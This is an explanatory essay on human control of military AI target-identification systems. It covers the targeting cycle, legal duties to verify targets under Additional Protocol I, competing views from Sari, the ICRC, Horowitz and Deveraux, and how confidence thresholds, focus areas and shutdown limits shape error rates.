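# Human control of military AI identification systems: who sets the targeting criteria and who can shut the system down

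## How AI identification fits into a decision to attack

An AI identification system is software that searches sensor and intelligence data for objects or people and labels them as possible military targets. Armed forces use it because satellites, drones and intercepted communications supply far more material than analysts can examine. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led U.S. Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Some systems only recommend targets to people, while others guide weapons that attack on their own once someone activates them. Governments, lawyers and officers disagree about which decisions people must make themselves in both cases.

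Software can mistakenly mark a school as a military site. Officials' accounts in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describe a similar error in a U.S. strike in Iran on 28 February 2026. Intelligence databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, though the reporting does not establish that AI chose the target. Well before software marks a building, people choose what it should search for and which area it should cover. Afterward, someone has to be able to notice a mistake and stop the software, the attack, or both. Who these people are, and how much they can decide, depends on how the software works and when it is used in the long procedure that armed forces follow before an attack.

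### From sensor data to a ranked list

AI identification starts with collecting data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the U.S. company Palantir that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' tracking signals and social media posts. In a typical system of this kind, a detection model marks the regions of each image that probably contain an object. A classification model compares each region with categories its developers gave it, such as truck, tank or radar, and assigns a score to the most likely one. If the score passes a set level, called the confidence threshold, the system reports a match and the object appears on the operator's screen. The software then follows the object from one image to the next, so that it doesn't count repeated sightings of one truck as separate trucks, and combines the track with other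 evidence, perhaps an intercepted call from the same spot. Finally, it ranks the objects by whatever measure of importance the users or developers have set. Palantir also claims that MetaConstellation's users can write their own rules for when it should alert them. Wood and colleagues take this from Palantir's own description, and they remark that journalists tend to repeat such descriptions without checking them.

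Military decision aids date from the 1970s. The early ones used decision trees that specialists built by hand, so an officer could read a rule such as "tracked vehicle with a turret" and know what the system was designed to detect. Developers now train models on large sets of examples, and a trained model contains no written rule of this kind. Whether it classifies an object as a tank depends on the pictures that somebody labelled "tank" during development. It can also return only the categories that somebody included, so a model with categories for barracks and warehouses but none for schools will either assign a school to one of its existing categories or report nothing.

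An AI identification system can mislabel a school as a "military site" because its classification model misclassifies an image or because it copies the label from an outdated entry in an intelligence database. Better image recognition helps only with the first error.

Correctly identifying an object in an image may not establish that it is a valid target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, meaning what the target does for the enemy. Analysts usually cannot observe function directly and have to infer it, sometimes with a good deal of speculation. Under NATO's targeting doctrine of November 2021, *AJP-3.9*, positive identification requires reasonable certainty, about function as well as location, that something is a valid military objective. Image recognition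 is strongest on appearance and position, and a school in a former barracks still looks a lot like a barracks.

When the target is a person, the software may have no physical appearance to rely on. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe systems that compare data on people's daily habits with data on existing suspects and flag those with similar habits. The search criterion is similarity to the suspects, so nobody needs to have specified which habits count.

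### The targeting cycle

Armed forces call the procedure that leads up to an attack and continues after it the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun condense it into four phases, while NATO uses six. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) bases its account of the NATO version on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

The process begins with the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political governing body, which approves broad target sets such as air defences or supply depots. In phase 1, the commander of the operation turns the council's guidance into military objectives. In phase 2, target development, staff analyse how the enemy's forces and facilities depend on one another, which can take months. They vet each candidate target, checking whether the intelligence is correct and the target does what they believe it does, and validate it against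 the objectives, the rules of engagement and the law. Advisers and representatives of the different services then discuss the candidates with the commander, who approves, suspends or rejects each one. Approved targets go onto the joint prioritised target list, which NATO treats as a formal order to engage them.

In the later phases, staff match a weapon to each target and estimate the harm to civilians (phase 3), the commander assigns targets to units (phase 4), the units plan and carry out their missions (phase 5), and staff assess the results (phase 6). Ekelhof stresses that the phases overlap and that the process moves backward as well as forward.

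Vetting should catch the wrongly marked school, but if the vetting staff check the mark against the same record that produced it, the mark will appear correct.

How much time staff have depends on whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know about and have put on a list. The U.S. Air Force plans these attacks 72 to 96 hours ahead, either for a set time or on call. Its example of an on-call target is a building that forces watch for days and that becomes a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives. Dynamic targeting deals with targets identified too late for the plan, including unexpected objects that meet the commander's criteria. Staff may have only minutes to go through the same steps as in deliberate targeting, ideally doing several at once. According to Air Force doctrine, both kinds of targeting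 can involve buildings or vehicles, since planners can schedule attacks on many mobile targets and a fixed building can suddenly become urgent.

NATO lets a commander who holds target engagement authority, the power to approve an attack, delegate it further down the chain of command where the operation plan permits. For planned missions, the U.S. Air Force normally passes this authority to the crew or weapon operator carrying them out. Other people will already have decided what the target building is, perhaps days earlier.

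Militaries can use AI at nearly every stage of targeting. In deliberate targeting, it proposes and ranks candidates for the target list, suggests munitions, and can map critical infrastructure to improve estimates of civilian harm. In dynamic targeting, it finds new objects in live feeds, tracks them, or alerts operators when a person they are looking for reaches a given place. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly sends such alerts based on mobile phone locations. Blanchard and Bruun doubt that AI yet contributes much to setting the overall goals in phase 1.

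Criteria for sensors predate AI identification systems. NATO's target selection standards specify how accurate and recent a detection must be, the minimum size of the object, and whether it moves. These standards define when a detection is good enough to shoot at. Validation covers what the object is and whether attacking it would be lawful. NATO cautions that calling something a "target" does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it.

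Armed forces mainly hope to gain speed from AI identification. In a sworn declaration quoted by Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the U.S. campaign against Iran had used more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, with the help of AI. That averages one target about every three minutes. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared part of the list long before the war, but it gives a sense of how much approval work there was.

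Ekelhof concludes that a debate about control starts too late if it looks only at the weapon. Most target selection happens in phase 2 of the targeting cycle, before anyone has launched a weapon, and intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. This conclusion seems right for planned operations. The argument is weaker for dynamic targeting, where a few people must complete all of phase 2 in the time available. Ekelhof leaves out self-defence because no elaborate targeting process precedes it.

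### Systems that advise and weapons that attack

A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets for people and applies no force itself. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by who makes the decision about a particular target. With an autonomous weapon, people decide beforehand in general terms, such as to attack radars of a certain type, and the weapon applies that decision to a specific radar at a specific time and place. With a decision-support system, a person makes the decision about the specific radar, based on what the software displays.

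So the risk to the mislabelled school differs in the two cases. The decision-support system puts a false entry on a screen, and harm follows only if people believe it and act on it. Several people have a chance to catch the error, but they also have reason to assume that somebody else already checked. They may also accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an autonomous weapon, the false match leads straight to an attack unless something intervenes. People can prevent the attack beforehand, by restricting what the weapon may attack and where, or during the mission, if they can still communicate with the weapon.

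A human *in the loop* must approve each attack, while a human *on the loop* watches a system that proceeds unless they stop it. The U.S. Patriot air-defence system can work either way. In manual mode the operator launches the interceptor, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages without waiting for the operator, who is then on the loop at most. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from the Patriot that a system's configuration, its rules of engagement and the command over it can decide whether it counts as an advisory tool or an autonomous weapon. Drones can be similarly hard to classify. Wood and colleagues discuss "last mile" targeting, in which software takes over the final part of an attack, for instance after the drone has lost contact with its operator. Some weapons have nobody in or on the loop. Dean Korsak, a retired U.S. Air Force officer, pointed out to Task & Purpose that a landmine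 cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall once in place.

Somebody who approves a recommendation after two seconds is as much "in the loop" as somebody who spends an afternoon on it, so the phrase is little guide to the quality of the decision. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain, the sequence from identifying a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. His test is whether commanders and operators retain appropriate judgement over the use of force. Most advisory systems would pass it on paper. But a system that ranks targets also affects which ones the commander looks at, and a test applied at the moment of approval will tend to miss that.

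### Three claims about control

The argument under examination goes further than Deptula's test. It holds that people must control the system before and after it produces a match, as well as approving what follows, and it comes down to these claims:

1. People define the search criteria, the description of what the system is to look for (also called the target profile).
2. People define the focus area, the place and period within which the system may search or attack.
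3. People hold shutdown authority, the right and the working means to stop the system or one of its functions.

These claims get some of their support from the legal duty of verification, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is a lawful military objective. For autonomous weapons, the claims resemble measures that Blanchard and Bruun find in the existing literature: limits on target types, duration and geographical range, and kill switches that work in real time. Extending the claims to decision-support systems is a bigger step. Blanchard and Bruun say that safeguards for those systems must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

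Almost everyone agrees that people choose the search criteria at some point, but they disagree about which people do so and how explicitly. Both kinds of system can move decisions about target types back to the design stage, years before a war and far from any commander. An operator may choose "command post" from a menu, but the developers' training examples determine what the software reports as one. Ekelhof argues that target selection has never belonged to a single person and that political leaders and commanders set its terms from above. This answers the concern as long as each level can see what the others decided, but it is much less reassuring when part of the decision lies in a training set that the commander has never examined.

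Armed forces want autonomous weapons for their reach, persistence and speed, and every limit on place or time, including a focus area, reduces those advantages. Dynamic targeting exists because targets appear where nobody planned for them. A boundary also does not protect a school inside it. For advisory systems, another objection is that a narrow search could leave a commander knowing less about the civilians nearby. Ekelhof thinks autonomous technologies might in some circumstances increase human control by giving people a better understanding of their surroundings. The concern about losing information has some force where the software only searches, but almost none where it can also attack. Much of the disagreement comes from discussing both cases at once.

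The first problems with shutdown authority are practical. One reason to build an autonomous weapon is that it can operate where the enemy jams communications, and a stop command cannot reach it there. Stopping a system can also be dangerous, since a crew that switches off an air-defence system during a missile attack may be killed as a result. Switching off a decision-support system does not withdraw the information it has already passed on. If a false entry has reached the joint prioritised target list, the mission will still go ahead unless somebody with authority over the attack cancels it. That may well be a different person in another headquarters, who has never seen the screen on which the mistake first appeared.

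## The legal argument that people must set criteria and verify targets

The three claims about control draw most of their legal support from Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article places a duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective and that the protocol does not protect it for some other reason. Customary law imposes the same duty, including on states that never joined the protocol.

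Because the provision addresses people, many lawyers conclude that machines cannot bear its duties. Almost everyone agrees that a machine cannot owe these duties or answer for a breach. But some lawyers also take the conclusion to mean that a machine may not do any of the legal work of verification on a person's behalf. Others disagree, and whether autonomous weapons can ever be lawful depends a good deal on who is right.

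### The duty to verify

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) examines what the duty requires when a weapon picks its own targets. The duty is one of effort, so attackers must do what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances. States negotiating the protocol chose this standard after rejecting a draft that required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives, which Britain considered an unrealistic absolute obligation. A commander may therefore consider the danger to a patrol that would have to check the target, or other units' need for the same surveillance drones.

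States disagree about how sure an attacker has to be. Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain expect reasonable certainty. Britain gives a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out attacks based on speculation. Sari agrees with scholars who reject a fixed level of certainty, because the certainty needed depends on how much the attack would achieve and on the risk from a misidentification. On that view, one confidence threshold is unlikely to suit both a tank in open desert and a lorry in a town. A confidence score measures how well an object matches a category, but lawfulness also depends on what the enemy is doing with the object, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that an attack would be lawful.

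The duty applies to the particular object the attacker is going to hit. Establishing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the vehicle in view is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. A UN tribunal took the same approach in the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. It looked for credible intelligence on the specific target and found none. The mere possibility that enemy troops were somewhere inside the walls was no defence.

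The duty to verify a target also continues until the attack. The British manual tells commanders to review target lists constantly, since a headquarters can stop being a military objective once the unit there moves out. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a building on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. So if nobody has checked the wrongly marked school against recent intelligence, the duty has not been met, however many people signed the list.

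Switzerland and Austria argued during the negotiations that only senior commanders could realistically meet these obligations. Most states now take a broader view. Britain applies the obligations to everyone from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack.

### Selection and verification in stages

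Selecting something means choosing it from among alternatives by some criteria. Sari argues that armed forces do this many times before an attack, as each stage of the targeting cycle narrows the pool of candidates. Political criteria come first, followed by military importance and the quality of the intelligence, while legal criteria apply throughout.

An autonomous weapon could in theory take over all of these filters, but deployed weapons take over only some because they lack the computing power and access to intelligence to do the rest. The most frequently cited possible exception is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that fighters reportedly used in Libya in 2020. The UN panel that reported the case did not establish that the drone carried out the earlier stages itself. At the other extreme, a missile that flies to fixed coordinates selects no targets itself. Sari focuses on weapons between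 these extremes, which people send to find and attack a category of target, such as a certain type of enemy vehicle.

Verification divides up in a similar way. Someone has to gather information about the object and its surroundings and assess how reliable that information is. Legal characterisation means deciding whether the facts make the object a military objective. The remaining part, individuation, means confirming that the object in the weapon's path is the one that was assessed. An outdated database entry for the school is an information error that a careful reliability check might catch. A crew that aimed at a real barracks next door but hit the school would have failed at individuation.

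Headquarters staff can do much of the verification weeks ahead, using intelligence about the target. In a planned attack, the duty to verify is complete only when positive identification just before the attack matches that intelligence to a physical object. When people leave the choice of object to a weapon, they know only the category of target at activation and have no particular object to identify. Sari concludes that they cannot fully discharge the duty at that point. It remains incomplete while the weapon searches, and the weapon performs part of the work that verification requires. The people who planned the attack remain responsible for the whole duty.

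This argument depends on the premise that verification concerns particular objects, which the drafting history and the case law support well. But none of the judgments Sari relies on for that premise involved a weapon that selected its own targets, and a court could still hold that an operator who did everything feasible before launch had done enough.

### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari applies the analysis to two Israeli weapons, drawing largely on their manufacturers' descriptions. The Harpy is a drone that attacks air-defence radars. It flies to an area its users have set, circles there and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile systems, dives onto a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Its users do not need to know where any radar is.

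The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and a model that recognises types of target. In normal use the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Rafael, the manufacturer, lets users decide whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another one, and has mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. For the sake of argument, Sari assumes a more independent version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attacks among them.

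| Part of verification | Harpy | More independent SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon detects radar signals in its area | The weapon's camera scans the area |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon compares signals with its library | People set the required certainty; the weapon compares images with features it has learned |
| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets | People decide before launch which types of object are lawful targets |
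| Individuation | The weapon confirms one radar and strikes at once | The weapon chooses among several objects and tracks one until impact |

With both weapons, people complete the legal characterisation before launch by setting the search criteria. The weapons differ in how closely their own tests follow the legal category. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by the signal that defines it as one. For the SPICE-250, the legally relevant fact might be that an object is an enemy gun, but the model has only the visual features associated with such guns in its training images. If those features are a poor guide to whether an object is an enemy gun, the bomb can hit something else even when people have characterised the category correctly.

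Rafael also says that the SPICE-250's model learns the characteristics of its targets, and that this happens before the strike. Sari notes that if a weapon went on adjusting its target profiles or its level of certainty by itself, it would be harder to distinguish between applying people's legal characterisation and changing it.

Even the Harpy leaves a problem, because a radar signal doesn't show whether civilians live nearby. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and nobody can weigh them without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it. According to Sari, this can't be done until the weapon has chosen an object. Planners could have the weapon send its sensor data to people to judge, but this slows the attack. They could automate the judgement, but almost all lawyers agree that current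 AI isn't capable of it. Or they could program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. That is technically easier, but it makes the weapon much less useful, and in many places some civilian object will be close enough to trigger it.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but says that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and cannot delegate that judgment.

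Proponents of this argument reason that legal status changes with context. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may produce much the same sensor reading as one about to shoulder it. Countries even disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC doubts that anyone could write all such cues into a target profile.

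The ICRC concludes that people must make the legal assessment before they activate the weapon, since afterwards it acts without them. They have to assess every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and the whole period, allowing for any changes they can reasonably foresee. Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams a city for a day. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to restrict how long, how widely and how often the weapons may strike. The treaty would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and would ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly.

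In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) repeated its warning about wounded and surrendering soldiers in a working paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. It also urged states to begin negotiating a treaty based on the group's draft.

Sari objects that the line between technical and legal tasks is far from clear. A weapon that matches sensor data to a profile is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and both are parts of verification. The more serious objection is that if only people may make the legal assessment, and they do not yet know of the object when they activate the weapon, nobody could ever use an autonomous weapon lawfully. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not, and Sari thinks they should therefore give up the categorical ban on delegation. Article 57 specifies who owes the duty but not what instruments they may use to fulfil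 it.

The ICRC could reply with the case of a navy that sends an autonomous weapon into a stretch of sea where it has good reason to believe that only enemy submarines could match the target profile. The commander doesn't need to know which submarine the weapon will find, because every possible match is a lawful target. Classifying the individual submarine then looks like a technical task. This reply holds only as long as the commander's belief about the area is sound, which is why the ICRC's limits on place, time and target type are so strict. It fails for weapons that search for civilian trucks in military use, because whether a truck is a lawful target depends on facts that the profile leaves out.

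So Sari seems right that Article 57 does not require people to carry out every step, and the ICRC seems right that people can responsibly let a system pick individual targets only when belonging to the target category nearly settles whether an attack is lawful. The two positions differ mainly over future weapons that could judge context better, which Sari's reading could permit but the ICRC's would exclude however well they performed.

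### Judgement before launch

Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also places the human role before launch, but with far fewer restrictions. The U.S. directive on autonomous weapons, which Horowitz's former Pentagon office rewrote in 2023, requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not mention a human in the loop. In Horowitz's view, that phrase falsely implies that people continuously supervise ordinary weapons.

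One example is a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where the enemy has cut communications. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile. Its seeker then looks for a target, and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz thinks people make the same accountable decision with this missile as with today's AIM-120, which has a less advanced seeker.

The Phalanx, a gun that has defended U.S. Navy ships since 1980, fits the argument too. Its operator exercises judgement by switching it to automatic mode when more missiles arrive than a person can handle. Horowitz considers an autonomous tank much harder to justify because it would meet a variety of targets and circumstances, and would expect it to operate under close oversight and on narrower missions.

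Brennan Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activation. He argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and choose when and where to use them. In his view, a trained and certified staff supplies the judgement that the policy requires when it plans a lawful attack. Deveraux would add a checklist that makes units set restrictions for each mission, and he warns against keeping the authority to launch at unnecessarily high levels of command.

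Both are right about ordinary weapons. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and no one takes Article 57 to forbid artillery for that reason. But a gunner chooses where the shell will land, and it lands soon afterwards. A weapon that searches for its target is different. Sari cites a comparison between the HARM, a missile that has only a short flight in which to find an enemy radar, and the Harpy, which can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles. A commander's knowledge of an area may be good at launch and badly out of date two hours later, particularly if civilians are moving through it. Judgement before launch is enough for a short flight over open sea, but the case for relying on it alone weakens as the search gets longer and the area busier.

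Deveraux cites landmines as a precedent for letting weapons kill without direct supervision. People design mines, give them a purpose and choose where to lay them, so by this definition they control them. The ICRC draws the opposite lesson. In 1996 states agreed on fencing, monitoring and time limits for mines. A year later an overwhelming majority decided that these measures were not enough for mines that people set off, and banned those mines. Control by design and placement evidently did not satisfy those states. Deveraux also proposes restrictions on targets and situations, but protection would then depend mostly on those restrictions.

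### What follows for search criteria and shutdown

All of these positions leave people to set the search criteria. Sari argues that people make the legal characterisation when they set those criteria, and the weapon then applies it. The ICRC says users must also understand how the sensors work, what the target profile contains and how the weapon might go wrong, because without that understanding they are firing blind. The Pentagon's approach relies more on testing. Horowitz expects tests to show, before a weapon is fielded, that it can identify the right aircraft or ship.

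None of this makes it lawful for a commander to pick a target category from a menu and let the manufacturer define it. Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide upon an attack, and a developer who labelled training images five years earlier does neither. The commander therefore needs to know enough about the criteria to judge whether a match is good evidence of a lawful target. It is unclear how much knowledge is enough. The feasibility standard presumably does not require a battalion commander to audit a training set, but someone in the chain of command would have to be able to vouch for it.

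Support for shutdown authority is weaker. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must do what they feasibly can to call off or interrupt an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that civilian harm would be excessive. But a mistake may never become apparent if nobody is watching, and the provision doesn't require weapons to have a stop command. The ICRC wants designers to let users monitor the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it, and to make the weapon destroy or disable itself where that is not possible. There is a precedent in the 1907 convention on sea mines, which required mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

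The ICRC also argues, from existing law alone, that a commander cannot excuse a lack of precautions on the grounds that the weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If the commander could feasibly have used another available weapon that let a person stop the strike, the rules may require choosing that one. Horowitz would accept a missile that nobody can overrule, at least where the enemy has cut communications. A remote stop is hardly feasible there, so the ICRC and Horowitz may disagree less about that case than about a weapon whose designers could have included a stop command but did not.

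Sari's reading allows either people or the weapon to make the later checks. The Harpy already cancels some attacks automatically, but only when the radar goes silent. This feature would not cancel an attack if a bus full of civilians stopped beside a radar that kept transmitting.

The position paper leaves out decision-support systems, and Sari discusses them mainly to distinguish them from weapons. Article 57 applies more simply to decision-support systems, because a person still decides on each attack and the software is one source of information. In national practice, Denmark expects several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another, so checking a database's label against the same database would not meet that expectation.

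Article 57(2)(b) is about cancelling attacks and doesn't cover switching off software that gives advice. The legal argument for shutting down a faulty advisory system is indirect. A staff that knows its system mislabels buildings but keeps relying on it without extra checks is hardly doing everything feasible to verify its targets.

### Who answers for an error

Horowitz considers the commander who authorised a weapon accountable for what it does. The ICRC also holds people accountable for judging whether their attacks are lawful, though its position paper does not discuss how to hold them to account in practice. Sari agrees that delegating tasks to a weapon relieves nobody of this duty. None of these views holds a machine responsible for its mistakes, and the UN expert group's draft text contains the same principle.

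But the commander named as responsible may not have broken the law. Suppose an autonomous weapon classifies the school as a barracks and destroys it. The commander had trained staff, a weapon that had passed its tests, and good reason to think that the area contained only military buildings. Article 57 requires commanders to do everything feasible, so a commander who did so has not breached it, even though the weapon hit a school. In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was contributing to military action. A commander who passes that test may have to explain the decision to investigators without having committed an offence.

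Under the ICRC's position, a breach would often come earlier, because activating a weapon when civilian objects in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it is already an indiscriminate attack. Investigators would then have to establish who activated the weapon and what that person knew about it and the area, which is easier than reconstructing why a model confused two buildings. Strict limits at activation therefore have a practical advantage, even for someone who accepts Sari's view that verification continues afterwards.

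Sari's division of verification could also help investigators find what went wrong. An outdated record, a bad match, an overly broad category and a strike on the wrong building are different failures, usually ones that different people had the chance to prevent. Some of those people will be developers, and Article 57 does not apply to them unless they also plan or decide upon attacks.

As a partial remedy, Deveraux proposes a system modeled on the military's reporting system for aviation accidents. Units would have to report and investigate unintended attacks under fixed procedures, and the findings would go to everyone involved in developing the weapon, training people on it and using it. This could lead developers to correct faulty criteria in every copy of a weapon. The system would not decide who was to blame, and it would depend on units reporting their own mistakes.

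## How search criteria, focus areas and shutdown work inside a system

Commanders control an identification system mainly through its settings. An operator can change some of these in seconds, but others reflect choices a developer made years earlier, and nobody at the front can change them. A person can stop the system only if they have permission to do so and their command can reach the machine.

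### Six settings and the people who control them

Six settings largely determine what a system reports or attacks. Armed forces differ in who chooses each setting, but some people are better placed than others to choose it.

| Setting | Who can set it in practice | What goes wrong if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Target classes | The developer creates the classes; the operator or commander picks from them | The system looks for everything it can recognise, including things nobody intends to attack |
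| Confidence threshold | The developer supplies a default; an operator may change it if the software allows | The default stays, even if the developer chose it for other terrain or another purpose |
| Area | The commander decides; planners or operators enter it | The range of the sensors or the weapon's fuel becomes the only limit |
| Duration | The commander decides; planners or operators enter it | The search continues on information that is going out of date |
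| Number of engagements | The commander decides, partly through how many munitions a unit loads | The weapon can attack until it runs out of ammunition |
| No-strike data | Data owners maintain the lists; commanders choose which to use; analysts confirm or reject new entries | The system gives no warning near protected sites |

Operators have the least control over target classes. They can deselect "warehouse", but to add a class such as "school", a developer has to collect and label images, then retrain and retest the model. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also generally requires a new senior review if a weapon's intended targets change substantially. Under the directive, an operator who chooses a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target group, but one who chooses a model of tank has not, so a weapon sent to find that model selects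 its own targets.

Users also have to know what a menu entry covers. In *Target profiles* (2020), Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons regulation, proposes banning systems if people cannot effectively understand the conditions under which the systems apply force, or if the systems could change those conditions themselves.

Commanders have more control over area, duration and the number of engagements. The *Rolling Text*, a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS), lists limits on these three and on target types as ways to restrict the scale of a weapon's operation. The clause omits the confidence threshold, which can affect the number of mistaken attacks as much as the area does.

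A weapon eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition even if nobody sets these limits. An advisory system has no such physical limit and can keep producing recommendations for months. Its nearest equivalent to a cap on engagements is an hourly cap on recommendations, which a unit could match to the number its analysts can check.

Some limits exist only as orders that people have to remember and apply. The U.S. Navy's *Battle Orders*, a training presentation for ships' captains, advises them to use standing orders to set engagement criteria and to state how much latitude the tactical action officer has when the captain grants that officer authority to release weapons. If a captain orders the crew to ignore contacts beyond a certain distance but nobody enters the distance in the software, those contacts will keep appearing on the screen, and under pressure somebody may act on one.

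### Thresholds and base rates

A classification model rarely separates targets from other objects perfectly. Most tanks may score above 0.8 and most lorries below 0.5, but a few lorries will outscore a few tanks. Lowering the threshold for labelling an object a tank finds more of the tanks but also mislabels more lorries, while raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once takes a better model or better images.

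The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate, the proportion of objects in the area that are targets. In an invented example, an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. The detector flags 90 per cent of the targets and only 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects. This gives 90 true alerts and 198 false ones, so 31 per cent of its 288 alerts are correct.

If the commander limits the search to a focus area that contains 1,000 objects, 80 of them real targets, the same detector gives 72 true alerts and about 18 false ones, so about 80 per cent of its alerts are correct. This share is higher than before because targets are eight times as common in the focus area.

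Alternatively, the commander could search the whole area with a stricter threshold, at which the detector flags 70 per cent of real targets and 0.2 per cent of other objects. That gives 70 true alerts and about 20 false ones. The share of correct alerts is almost as high as with the focus area, but the detector misses 30 real targets.

| Invented example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts correct | Real targets missed |
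|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, looser threshold | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| Focus area, looser threshold | 72 | 18 | 80% | 28 |
| Whole area, stricter threshold | 70 | 20 | 78% | 30 |
| Focus area, stricter threshold | 56 | 2 | 97% | 44 |

The general rule is:

share correct = (d × T) ÷ (d × T + f × N)

Here T is the number of real targets, N is the number of other objects, d is the proportion of real targets that the detector flags, and f is the proportion of other objects that it flags by mistake. A focus area changes T and N, and a threshold changes d and f. A commander can also change N directly, such as by closing a road to civilian traffic. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, treats controls on the environment of use as separate from controls on the weapon's parameters.

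Across the whole area, the looser threshold finds 20 more real targets and produces 178 more false alerts, or about nine for each extra target. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false alert and what a missed target might do. If the missed target is a launcher about to fire at a city, a few wasted hours of analysts' time matter little. A developer who sets the default threshold can't know the consequences in each case, so the commander should at least see the trade-off.

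The consequences of a false alert depend greatly on whether the system advises or attacks. In an advisory system, the 198 false alerts mostly waste time, provided that somebody really checks them. At two minutes each, checking all 288 alerts takes almost ten hours. In an autonomous weapon, each false alert could become an attack. A threshold that is sensible for searching may therefore be indefensible for attacking, even with the same model, so a system that does both needs a separate threshold for each.

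Focus areas also lose their value as targets move. If 70 of the 80 targets leave the focus area overnight and civilian vehicles take their places, the area still contains 1,000 objects but only 10 targets. At the looser threshold, the detector then gives nine true alerts and about 20 false ones, so the share of correct alerts is back at 31 per cent, even though the operator's map may look the same. A focus area should therefore expire after a set time unless somebody reviews fresh intelligence and decides to renew it.

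The 2 per cent false-alarm rate is also an average, and mistakes tend to cluster. If the focus area covers a district full of buildings that resemble barracks, the detector might flag 10 per cent of the non-targets there. It would then produce 92 false alerts and 72 true ones, so fewer than half of its alerts would be correct. Commanders tend to draw focus areas around enemy positions, and in a town those may be the places with the most objects that the detector could mistake for targets.

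So a unit needs to know the detector's error rates for the place where it will use the system. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a U.S. policy group, American personnel tried to use Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, to follow refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion. Maven's training images had come mainly from Afghanistan, and it wasn't useful until the programme added satellite images of Ukraine. The group takes this account from a podcast interview and gives no error rates, but a threshold chosen in Afghanistan would have been no more useful in Ukraine.

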